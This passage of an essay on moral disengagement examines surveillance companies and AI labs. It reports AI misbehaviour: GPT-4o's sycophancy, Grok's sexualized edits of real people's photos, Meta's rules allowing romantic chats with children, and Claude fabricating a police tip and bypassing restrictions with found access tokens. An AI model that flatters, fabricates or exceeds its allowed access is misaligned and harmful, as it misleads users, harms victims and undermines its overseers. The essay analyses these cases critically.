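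An employee who throws out a customer because of a phone alert may be displacing responsibility onto the algorithm. But employees who were instructed to approach people had little choice. The decision that matters is the executives' decision to buy the system, write the instruction and keep both for years. Nothing public shows what they thought about it. Like the officials Bandura describes, they may have avoided asking a question because they feared the answer. It is at least as likely that nobody read the clause disclaiming accuracy, since such clauses are so routine in software contracts that buyers learn to skip them. Carelessness explains everything in the complaint, and the FTC did not need to show anything worse.

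### What the cases have in common

In every case the company could point to someone else who controlled part of what happened. It also kept a part for itself.

| Company | What someone else controlled | What the company controlled | Best evidence of its leaders' thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO | Governments chose the phones | The accounts and servers that infected them | Sworn testimony, in extracts chosen by WhatsApp |
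| Microsoft | Unit 8200 chose what to store | Whether to supply it, and the billing records | Smith's message to employees |
| Palantir | ICE chose whom to deport | Whether to build and renew the system | A letter to EFF and reported internal messages |
| Flock | Customers chose their sharing settings | The federal pilots, and which settings existed | Langley's admission |
| Rite Aid | The vendor wrote the software | The watchlist, the testing and the instructions to staff | None |

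Such excuses are hard to dismiss because NSO's customers did choose the targets, and Flock's customers did run many of the searches. The excuses mislead where they leave out the company's own part, and an investigator can look for such omissions without knowing what anyone felt. It usually helps to ask which steps would not have happened if the company's staff had stopped work for a month.

The companies often held the information that undermined their excuses. Microsoft had its billing records, Flock had its logs, and Rite Aid had its contract. This weakens a plea of ignorance but doesn't establish moral disengagement, because large organizations overlook what is in their files for many ordinary reasons. Continuing after someone has pointed out the evidence is a stronger sign of moral disengagement. NSO did so repeatedly, while Microsoft and Flock changed course within weeks.

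NSO's public statements can fairly be called displacement of responsibility, as can Flock's claim about control where it concerned the federal pilots. Palantir's public reasons take the form of moral justification. These labels describe statements, not what the speakers were thinking. Inferences about their thinking are weakest for Rite Aid, where naming any mechanism would be guesswork, and only a little stronger for Palantir, whose leaders may simply hold different values from their critics. Microsoft is the best example of a company reversing its conduct, but it is unknown whether its managers had been excusing their earlier conduct to themselves.

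Reporters, a lawsuit or a regulator exposed each of these five cases. An executive who turned down a contract on moral grounds, or canceled an order after reading the vendor's disclaimer, would usually go unreported. The cases therefore can't show how often surveillance companies excuse themselves in these ways, or whether they do it more than other businesses.

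## What do the records of chatbot and AI model companies show?

Most of the companies in the surveillance cases could point to another organization, such as a government customer or a software vendor. Chatbot companies mostly deal directly with the public, so they have to point to something else, perhaps the user, favorable test results or the model itself. Some also publish their own accounts of what went wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in two of these four cases. That is to their credit, although the companies choose which facts to include.

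### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version told people what they wanted to hear, a behavior called sycophancy. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

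OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved the update. Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk with the model, checks for safety problems, and gives the new version to a small share of users to see how they react (an A/B test). This time the automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the experienced staff said the model "felt" slightly off.

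OpenAI's expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem with the GPT-4o update, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it, but none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well to it. A week later, it described that decision as "the wrong call".

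OpenAI's public explanation changed a little. The company first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a copy of the statement on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, it published a fuller account that included the testers' doubts. OpenAI also wrote there, "We didn't catch this before launch". That is true in the sense that nobody had identified the problem as sycophancy, but it is generous to the company, since some of its own experts had noticed that something was wrong.

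The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, commenting on the day OpenAI published its account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' opinions (Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI, the metrics did not quite replace human judgment. People saw that the two kinds of evidence conflicted, discussed what to do, and made the bad decision to follow the metrics.

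The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, though, because the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests count those same ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a trial, whether or not its answers are good for anyone. Similarly, if Ardley had adjusted its cameras to produce more alerts, a rise in alerts would not have shown that the cameras worked. OpenAI recognized part of this problem when it wrote that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

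If anyone at OpenAI morally disengaged, displacement of responsibility is the mechanism that fits best. A product manager could comfortably believe that users were responsible for the decision because they had liked the product. Disregard of consequences fits less well, because there was no measurement of sycophancy to ignore, and the company says it didn't yet treat people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as a primary focus.

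The managers may instead have made an ordinary mistake. Experienced testers often feel that a new version is slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. Competition with other laboratories may also have made the managers reluctant to delay, although OpenAI doesn't mention it. OpenAI's later account is also some evidence against displacement of responsibility. It said that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and blamed its own decision when it could have blamed the ratings.

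The best evidence would be OpenAI's record of earlier launches, which it has not published. If managers had sometimes held back a model because the testers disliked it, then they weighed the testers' views this time and got it wrong. If they had never done so, consulting the testers was mostly for show, and managers could feel they had sought advice without any risk of having to stop the launch.

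The changes OpenAI promised do address the weakness. Behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, and OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. Whether it keeps that commitment depends on what managers do the next time testers are uneasy about a version that users love. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and said it would announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one. It tightened its release reviews again in 2026, after pausing some of its training.

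### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children

OpenAI's managers had only a vague warning, whereas Meta's questionable decision was in writing. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta's staff and contractors used to decide what behavior was acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The document is more than 200 pages long, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carried the Reuters story.

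Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the document itself, as reported in a story republished by Global News.

Whoever wrote the passage in Meta's rules knew that it concerned children. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* describes a section on users who say they are children, with sample answers. Reuters reported that the rules also barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so the writer had considered what to allow as well as what to forbid.

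The company's key internal label was "acceptable", which did not necessarily mean "ideal or even preferable". This caveat mainly limits what the label means, though it sounds like a safeguard. If a contractor marks an answer as acceptable, nobody corrects it, and the model can go on producing answers like it.

Meta publicly confirmed that the guidelines document was genuine but said that the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and did not revise them until the reporting.

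"Error" could describe two different events. In one, someone wrote a bad passage and the reviewers missed it. Reviewers of a 200-page document usually read the parts that concern their own department and assume that somebody else has read the rest. A lawyer might check the pages on defamation and an engineer the pages on formatting. That would be a nearly pure case of diffusion of responsibility, and the chief ethicist's name on the list could have made it worse by reassuring everyone else that someone had dealt with the ethics.

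The other possibility is that reviewers read the passage and left it in. "Error" would then be a euphemism for a decision that looked bad in public. The rules may have made that decision easier by showing reviewers each permitted answer next to a worse, forbidden one. This resembles advantageous comparison, though rules about borderline cases have to be written this way for contractors to apply them consistently.

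Later court documents suggest that the problem went beyond one passage that slipped through. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages from early 2024 that New Mexico had filed in its attorney general's lawsuit over child safety on the company's platforms. In them, senior child-safety staff objected to romantic AI characters that presented themselves as under 18. Meeting notes describe Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as wanting looser limits than his staff had proposed and as framing the subject around choice and avoiding censorship. Another employee wrote that staff had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

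Meta replied that the state had picked its documents selectively. It pointed out that in the same messages Zuckerberg directed that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. This is a fair point, and it matters for the theory because it suggests that he had a standard on the subject and was arguing about where to apply it.

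One side in a lawsuit selected these internal messages, so they are good evidence that safety staff raised the risk, but not of how often the company followed their advice. They do not show that Zuckerberg saw the passage on "romantic or sensual" conversations, but they weaken any claim of ignorance about the general subject, since child safety staff had warned about romantic chatbots well over a year before Reuters published the rules.

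Choice and free expression are moral reasons, and Zuckerberg may have believed what he said. To tell whether these principles were convictions or rationalizations, an investigator could ask whether he applied them when doing so hurt the company. A rule giving parents an off switch would also have given them more choice. If the employee's message is accurate, Meta's leaders turned that rule down, so choice can't have been their only reason. They might still have had other good reasons, such as protecting teenagers' privacy. Meta later promised parental controls, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

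### Grok and other people's photographs

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let users of its social network X edit any picture on the site with its chatbot, Grok, without needing permission from the person who had posted it. Within days, users were replying to women's photographs and telling Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok was posting the results publicly under the originals. Some of the people in the pictures were children.

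xAI had reason to expect this. Its own usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge had tried the "spicy" setting on Grok's video tool and received topless footage of the singer Taylor Swift without having asked for nudity. Little is public about what people said inside the company. CNN quoted an unnamed source who said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" in Grok, which is thin evidence but consistent with what he has said in public.

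Musk publicly placed responsibility on the users. On 3 January he wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 14 January he wrote that Grok produces images only when users ask for them, and that he knew of no naked images of minors that it had generated.

Both later statements may be true, but they don't address most of the complaint. Many of the pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear, so a denial about nakedness doesn't cover them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from invented ones, so it doesn't show how many people Grok's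 users harmed, though even a small fraction of three million would be a great many.

Users are partly responsible. Someone who asks a machine to undress a classmate has done something wrong, and punishing that person is reasonable. But the user controlled only the request. The company decided that Grok would accept photographs of other people, make this kind of edit, and publish the result where the victim and her friends could see it. It also chose not to ask the person in the picture for permission.

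The company's later changes to Grok showed how much it controlled. On 9 January it limited image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers. X said it did this because it can identify paying users and hold them to account. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims because it made the abuse a paid feature. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month, and women whose pictures had been altered sued.

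If X could block these edits in mid-January, it could probably have blocked them before Christmas. Some filters need real examples of abuse before they work well, but a request to put a stranger in a bikini isn't hard to recognize. The same point about control applies to Flock's mandatory guardrails.

Musk's blaming of Grok's users fits displacement of responsibility better than any other case among the chatbot companies. But the term describes what he said, not necessarily why he said it. He has argued for years that platforms should permit whatever the law permits, and if he sincerely believes that, he may feel no guilt about Grok. Grok differs from a tool like a pen, whose manufacturer nobody blames for a forged letter, because it already refused some requests and xAI chose which ones. xAI's own usage policy also counts against the explanation that Musk was acting on a sincere belief,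 because the company had a standard on pictures of real people and released a feature that made the standard very easy to break.

Around New Year, a user told Grok to write an apology for a sexualized image it had made of two young girls. Several news outlets reported that Grok had apologized, which displaced responsibility from xAI to the chatbot. Another user asked Grok for a defiant refusal to apologize and got one. No xAI employee had apologized in either case, but readers of the news reports could easily have thought that someone had.

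### Claude and the Philadelphia police

Grok's "apology" put the blame on a program. Fault is harder to assign in Anthropic's account of its own model's behavior, because the model did things no employee had told it to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models misbehaved on real websites. The best known began in July with an automated test in which Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

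Claude filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the text, in which the writer recalls "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic noted that the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

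Anthropic's instructions to the model are the closest thing to an internal record of what its staff had in mind. They barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. Somebody had therefore thought about how a program acting on random websites might do damage. The list was sensible, but Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Nothing public shows whether anyone raised that risk beforehand.

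On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip 72 days earlier. The police say the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic's note gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

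In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. It built software that blocked all the reported cases when tested on them, and said it was changing how it trains its models. It also notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

Anthropic's report sorts the cases into four categories, each worded with Claude as the subject, as in "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". A suspicious reader could call this displacing responsibility onto the algorithm, since the wording mentions no employee and seems to give the software a duty that it broke. Porter and colleagues would object that a machine can have tasks but not duties. The people who wrote the instructions had the duty, and the instructions allowed forms.

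The opposite reading is that Anthropic was simply describing what happened. No employee wrote the tip or knew about it, and "Anthropic sent the police a false tip" would suggest that someone meant to. Engineers also need to describe what a model did before they can fix the problem.

Whether it is accurate to name the model as the actor depends on the case. In another incident, a Claude model working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In a separate case, the same model found working tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and bypassed the map to reach the server behind it. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Naming Claude as the actor is accurate there, because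 the model found a method nobody had suggested.

That explanation doesn't fit the police tip, because Claude met no restriction to work around. It had to invent a task for each page and carry it out, and on a page with a tip form the most likely task is to send a tip. Anthropic said that Claude seemed only to be producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The tip was therefore largely a result of the test's design, and a plain version of the sentence would start with the company: "Anthropic had a program perform made-up tasks on live websites chosen at random, without telling it to leave forms alone." Anthropic published every fact needed to write that sentence, which is unusual for a company trying to shift blame to its software, but it left readers to put them together.

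Two other phrases in the report resemble Bandura's mechanisms. Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". As far as anyone knows, that is true of the tip, but a spam label kept it from the detectives, and police officials didn't explain how it got that label. Anthropic also called the cases much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. This has the form of an advantageous comparison, but it also helps readers judge how worried to be. Anthropic took all its evaluations off the live internet, which it probably would not have done if it had used the comparison to reassure itself.

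Anthropic has not always named the model as the cause. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that in July the company described those earlier break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, because an open network path had given Claude access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about. In September Anthropic called Claude's actions in the same incidents "misaligned", though narrow in scope. The later explanation was less comfortable for the company, because it identified a defect in the product Anthropic sells rather than a badly configured test.

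Blaming the algorithm is a much better excuse for a company that bought the system than for the company that made it. A Rite Aid manager who said "the system matched her" was blaming another company's product. When Anthropic says "Claude did it", it is blaming its own product, so people will naturally ask who trained Claude and gave it the task.

For 72 days, a police database held a false statement about a murder, and Anthropic, whose software had put it there, didn't know. No description of Claude can explain this delay, because people at Anthropic had decided how closely to watch a program that was acting on strangers' websites and how soon to read its logs. Most likely, they expected a harmless test of a small model to stay harmless, so nobody was assigned to look. That is closer to negligence than to moral disengagement, unless someone had suggested checking the logs earlier and been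 told it wasn't worth the time. The nine or ten days after 28 September are different, because by then the company knew. It spent them finishing a technical review. Wanting to do that before calling the police is reasonable, but the police needed only the date and the name of the website to find the tip.

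## When is "if we don't, someone worse will" a reason, and when an excuse?

OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic compete with one another, so each can defend a risky release by saying that a rival would otherwise do it first. Suppose another firm, Brackwell, sells face-matching cameras that would wrongly stop forty people a night in the housing authority's buildings, while Ardley's would wrongly stop fifteen. Ardley's chief executive could likewise say, "If we don't sell to them, Brackwell will."

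She isn't denying the harm or blaming the authority for it, and she may be right. That makes her replaceability argument harder to judge than most of the excuses in the surveillance and chatbot cases.

### What has to be true

The argument is that Ardley does better by selling than by staying out, because someone will put cameras in these buildings whatever Ardley does, and Ardley's cameras would do less harm than the alternative.

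The two claims aren't enough to support that conclusion. Brackwell must also be likely to win the contract if Ardley withdraws, and its cameras must be worse. Ardley's sale has to replace Brackwell's instead of adding to it. Ardley must also have no better option, but it may have one, since it could ask the authority for three months to repair the software.

If Brackwell would certainly get the contract, selling reduces wrongful stops from 40 a night to 15. If Brackwell has only a one-in-four chance, staying out leads to an average of 10 wrongful stops a night, while selling still leads to 15. Selling reduces the average only if Brackwell's chance is above 37.5 percent, which is 15 divided by 40.

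Ardley's entry may also change what Brackwell does. If losing the contract makes Brackwell cut its testing short and put its cameras into a neighboring city of the same size a year early, Ardley's sale causes forty extra wrongful stops a night for that year. Let *p* be the chance that Brackwell would have won the contract, and *q* the chance that losing it makes Brackwell hurry. Selling does less expected harm only when 15 + 40*q* is smaller than 40*p*.

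| Chance that Brackwell would win the contract (*p*) | Chance that losing makes it hurry (*q*) | Wrongful stops a night if Ardley stays out | Wrongful stops a night if Ardley sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40 | 15 |
| 50% | 0% | 20 | 15 |
| 25% | 0% | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 20% | 20 | 23 |
| 100% | 100% | 40 | 55 |

In the fourth row, a one-in-five chance of speeding up a competitor reverses the conclusion. Ardley's chief executive could easily leave *q* out, because the people Brackwell stops in the next city will never appear in Ardley's records. For companies building the most capable AI models, *q* may be the number that matters most. An impressive release by one company can bring its rivals more money and urgency. Part of the harm is that everyone then has less time to make the next model safe.

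Politicians use the argument too. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites Boris Johnson, who as a British minister in 2016 opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said other Western countries would fill the gap "with nothing like the same compunctions". He was claiming both that other countries would step in and that they would be less careful, and both claims need evidence.

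Even with good evidence, "if we don't, someone worse will" only persuades people who judge an act by its results. Someone who thinks it is wrong to have innocent people stopped, whoever else might do it, will reject the argument even when selling the system would mean fewer such stops.

### Mice, donations and vaccines

Economists have tested how much people's choices change when they think someone else would do the same thing. This research grew out of a well-known experiment, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), which gave people a choice between money and the life of a healthy mouse. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took €10 and let the researchers gas the mouse. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, 72 percent of the sellers accepted €10 or less for the mouse's life. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

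In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that in the earlier experiment, people deciding alone had chosen once, while bargainers had played ten rounds. They ran a similar experiment in which taking money canceled a donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. In a single round, 41 percent of people deciding alone and 42 percent of bargainers took 10 Swiss francs or less. Over ten rounds, 69 and 75 percent did so at least once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the earlier experiment was therefore due to repetition rather than the market.

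Bargaining between two people is also a poor test of the replaceability argument, because either of them can save the mouse by refusing. Falk and colleagues ran a much better test with groups of eight. Each member chose between €10 and nothing without knowing what the others would do, and if anyone took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a €15 donation per person to a charity for children with cancer, and then had the members of some groups choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices.

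| Experiment | Took the money when deciding alone | Took the money in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, choosing at the same time (252 people) | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Donation, choosing at the same time (241 people) | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| Donation, choosing in turn (240 people, compared with the separate group of 121 who decided alone in the row above) | 39.7% | 72.1% |

Every mouse in the groups died, and none of the groups whose members chose at the same time made a donation. People who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were much more likely to take the money. But about 18 percent of those who felt certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused.

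The groups that chose in turn are the most like an industry. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95 percent of those who came later did too. Of the people who went first, 43 percent took the money, close to the rate among people deciding alone. In a surprise second round, after seeing how their group had behaved, 77 percent of them took it.

The argument was nearly always true in these experiments, so they don't show that people fall for it when it is false. Participants overrated their influence. In the donation groups that chose at the same time, the chance that all seven others would refuse was about 0.2 percent, and almost everyone thought it was higher. The experiments do show that a true belief about what others will do can lead people to join in when they would have refused alone. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have put the moral cost of killing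 eight mice at about €71, yet people let it happen for €10 each. By their own values, they would have done better on average if everyone had refused.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) tested how people behave when others can do the harm if they refuse. Five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and each trade canceled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. When each person could make only one trade, 75.5 percent of the possible trades went ahead, and with a limit of three, 78.3 percent did. When anyone could make all the trades, so that no one person's refusal could stop one, 99 percent went ahead. By the end, a buyer and a seller were canceling €1.50 of vaccines to share a profit of 20 cents. Participants rated such trades as somewhat inappropriate whichever rules they had traded under, so the rules changed their conduct but not their standards,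 much as Bandura's theory predicts.

The researchers then told some traders that many people had tried to trade at the same point in an earlier session, and told others that nobody had. Both groups traded under the same rules, with no limits. Among traders who moved first, 70 percent of those told that many had tried to trade did so themselves, compared with 44 percent of those told that nobody had. The second group's information came from a session with tighter limits, so it made them too optimistic about their own market, and they behaved better because of it. This is the best evidence that the belief changes conduct whether or not it is true.

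Ziegler and colleagues also point out that the belief that someone else will act can be self-fulfilling. Traders who care about the vaccines trade because they expect others to, which gives the others the same reason to trade. Likewise, a laboratory that speeds up because its rivals are speeding up gives them a reason to keep doing so.

There is some evidence that social norms limit the use of this excuse. The 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reported that people used the excuse where no norm existed, but not where a norm clearly condemned the selfish act. The 2023 version (Bartling and Özdemir) presents this more cautiously, as a possibility that fits the data. The vaccine traders kept trading despite a norm against it, though a mild one. Few people agree on when it is wrong to release an AI model, so the excuse is probably easier to use there than for selling a drug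 that failed its trials.

Falk and Szech (2016), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, an earlier version of the group study, let people choose whether to make their own decision less decisive. Almost a third paid to do so, according to Ziegler and colleagues. This suggests they wanted an excuse, because someone weighing consequences has no reason to pay for less influence over them.

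### Writing the argument into the rules

Two AI companies have put a version of the argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's scaling policy at the time had a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger a rival had already created. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

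These clauses set a stricter test than "Brackwell will". They apply after a rival has acted, so the company doesn't have to guess what the rival might do. OpenAI's conditions also cover several of the premises the argument depends on. The weak point is the claim that a second dangerous system adds little risk. That depends on who can use each system and for what, and a second one may reach people the first did not.

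The clauses also affect each other. If two companies may each relax when the other does, a small relaxation by one permits the other to relax too, and both can end up with much weaker safeguards than either began with. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival would prevent this if both companies made and kept it, because they can't both relax and each remain stricter than the other. But each would be comparing safeguards it knows well with a competitor's that it sees from outside.

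### Leaving and staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

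Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". He stayed at the company, which Stanciuc takes to mean that he finds the argument about competitors a good enough reason to keep working there. That is plausible, although he doesn't give his reasons in the posts she quotes. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies.

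Hubinger's reply is hard to fit into Bandura's theory. He named the worst possible outcome, gave it a probability and said his employer had no plan for it, which is close to the opposite of using euphemisms or disregarding consequences. If he has disengaged, it would be by treating the race as other people's responsibility, but he wrote nothing to that effect.

He and Coxon agree about the danger. People in their position who disagree about staying probably differ over the same two quantities as in Ardley's case. A careful company's withdrawal would leave the same race with less caution if the other companies would carry on regardless, but it might slow them down if they are hurrying partly because of that company. Neither man's posts, as Stanciuc quotes them, contain evidence on either point, and such evidence would be hard to get.

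An employee can also argue that if they leave, someone who cares less will take their place. This is often true of one resignation, but the argument is weaker when many people consider leaving at once, as with Bengio's appeal, because a company can replace one researcher more easily than a department. Leaving can also be an excuse. A person who resigns avoids complicity whether or not the risk goes down, so it is fair to ask them too what they expect their decision to change.

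### Does the theory assume what it has to prove?

Someone who stays could object that this discussion is unfair because calling their argument moral disengagement assumes that the work is wrong. If it isn't wrong, they have nothing to disengage from. A critic can then use the label to explain why people believe the argument without answering it. This is a strong objection. Moral justification is the mechanism most open to this abuse, but "ours is safer than theirs" also has the form of an advantageous comparison, even when it is true.

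Researchers in business ethics have proposed defining moral disengagement as reasoning in which people start from the judgment that it is wrong for someone to do a certain thing, then selectively shift that judgment toward "that isn't wrong" or "that person isn't responsible". Because the starting point is the person's own judgment, an observer doesn't have to settle whether building powerful AI is wrong, but does need evidence that the person once thought so, or still thinks so when others do it.

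It is still hard to tell a reason from an excuse, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A researcher who once thought the work wrong might examine the replaceability argument, find its premises true and decide the work is not wrong. Someone who is disengaging differs only in reinterpreting the standard selectively, in one convenient case, while keeping it everywhere else.

The definition also helps in analyzing the argument because it distinguishes denying that an act is wrong from denying responsibility for it. "Our cameras stop fewer innocent people than Brackwell's would" is a reason to think that selling isn't wrong, and evidence can support it. "Brackwell would have done it anyway" is often used to claim that Ardley isn't responsible, which no evidence about Brackwell can support. What a rival would have done affects how much good Ardley could do by refusing, but Ardley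 still sold the cameras, and on Porter and colleagues' test it is still a cause of each wrongful stop.

Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, went to prison for helping hide the company's losses. Falk and colleagues quote him acknowledging that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

### Telling a reason from an excuse

An investigator can look for signs that the argument guided the decision, and the easiest to check is when the argument first appeared. If Ardley's chief executive compared the two firms' error rates in a memo written before she approved the release, the comparison could have guided her. It couldn't have if Brackwell first came up when a reporter called after the release. OpenAI and Anthropic do well on this test because they published their clauses in advance, although a company can also prepare an excuse early.

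A better sign is whether the argument could ever have led to "no". By the chief executive's reasoning, she should stay out if Brackwell's chance of winning falls below 37.5 percent, or if Brackwell's software turns out to be more accurate than hers. If she can't name any fact that would have changed her mind, her decision didn't depend on the argument. The same test applies to Palantir's "need to engage". Companies can pass it more easily if they decide in advance what would make them stop.

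She should also be willing to accept the argument from her rival. Brackwell's chief executive may be telling his staff that if they don't sell, Ardley will. If she thinks this is a weak excuse from him, she needs to point to a difference between the firms, such as their error rates. Saying "We are the responsible ones" is not enough, because he believes that too, and they can't both be running the safer company. This test is probably the best of the four for identifying moral disengagement, because it bears directly on whether a person is applying a standard selectively.

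The last test is whether anyone checks the premises. People who rely on a claim about a competitor usually want to know if it is true, especially when a mistake would needlessly hurt strangers. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's release before changing its own safeguards is such a check, provided that someone outside the team waiting to launch does it. Between AI companies, the most important premise is how a rival will respond. It is also the hardest to check, so honest people may have to act on a guess. They can still record the guess with a date and later compare it with what the rival did.

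The four tests identify people who mean what they say, but those people can still be wrong, and an excuse can happen to be correct. If participants in the mouse experiment had checked their beliefs, they would have found that they had even less influence than they thought, and more of them would probably have taken the money. Ardley's chief executive could apply the last test in an afternoon by asking the housing authority whether Brackwell had bid.

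## Can a survey measure moral disengagement inside a company?

The notes Ardley's chief executive made and the checks she carried out could show whether she meant what she said about Brackwell. Psychologists usually test for moral disengagement more directly, by asking people how far they agree with typical excuses. Such a survey is cheap and can be anonymous, but what it measures depends on whether the questions are about people in general, the respondent's employer or one particular decision.

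### A lasting tendency or a single decision

A propensity to morally disengage is a person's lasting tendency to use these excuses. Disengagement in a single decision may depend more on the situation than on the person's character. Ardley's chief executive might rarely make excuses but still have made them in the two weeks before a $4 million contract lapsed. Her head of sales might make excuses every day without ever having approved a release. Researchers often call both the tendency and the single instance "moral disengagement", and some treat them as the same.

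To measure moral disengagement in a particular decision, a researcher has to ask about that decision soon afterwards, for example whether the customer was responsible for what followed. Few companies would welcome such questions in the week of a launch, and a question might suggest an excuse that the respondent hadn't thought of. Measuring a person's general tendency to disengage is much easier, because the same survey statements suit any adult in any job.

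Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled earlier studies of moral disengagement at work and found more misconduct among people who disengaged more. The link did not differ significantly between studies that measured a general tendency to disengage and studies that measured disengagement in a particular situation. A measure of the tendency is therefore a reasonable guide to which groups will misbehave more, but it can't show whether a particular person disengaged on a particular day.

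The pooled results also support part of Bandura's explanation. People who disengaged more were less likely to notice that a choice was a moral one, judged wrongdoing less severely and expected to feel less guilt, and these differences helped explain their misconduct. But they reported more guilt and shame after misbehaving, so their excuses seem to work better before the act than after it.

Ogunfowora and colleagues found that euphemistic labeling was more strongly linked to misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility was. They had few studies to compare, but this is some evidence that people who use soft wording also behave worse, which most experiments on euphemism don't test. *Do ethics matter?*, a separate meta-analysis, found that people who disengage more also do less to help colleagues and their employer beyond their formal duties, with a correlation of −0.34.

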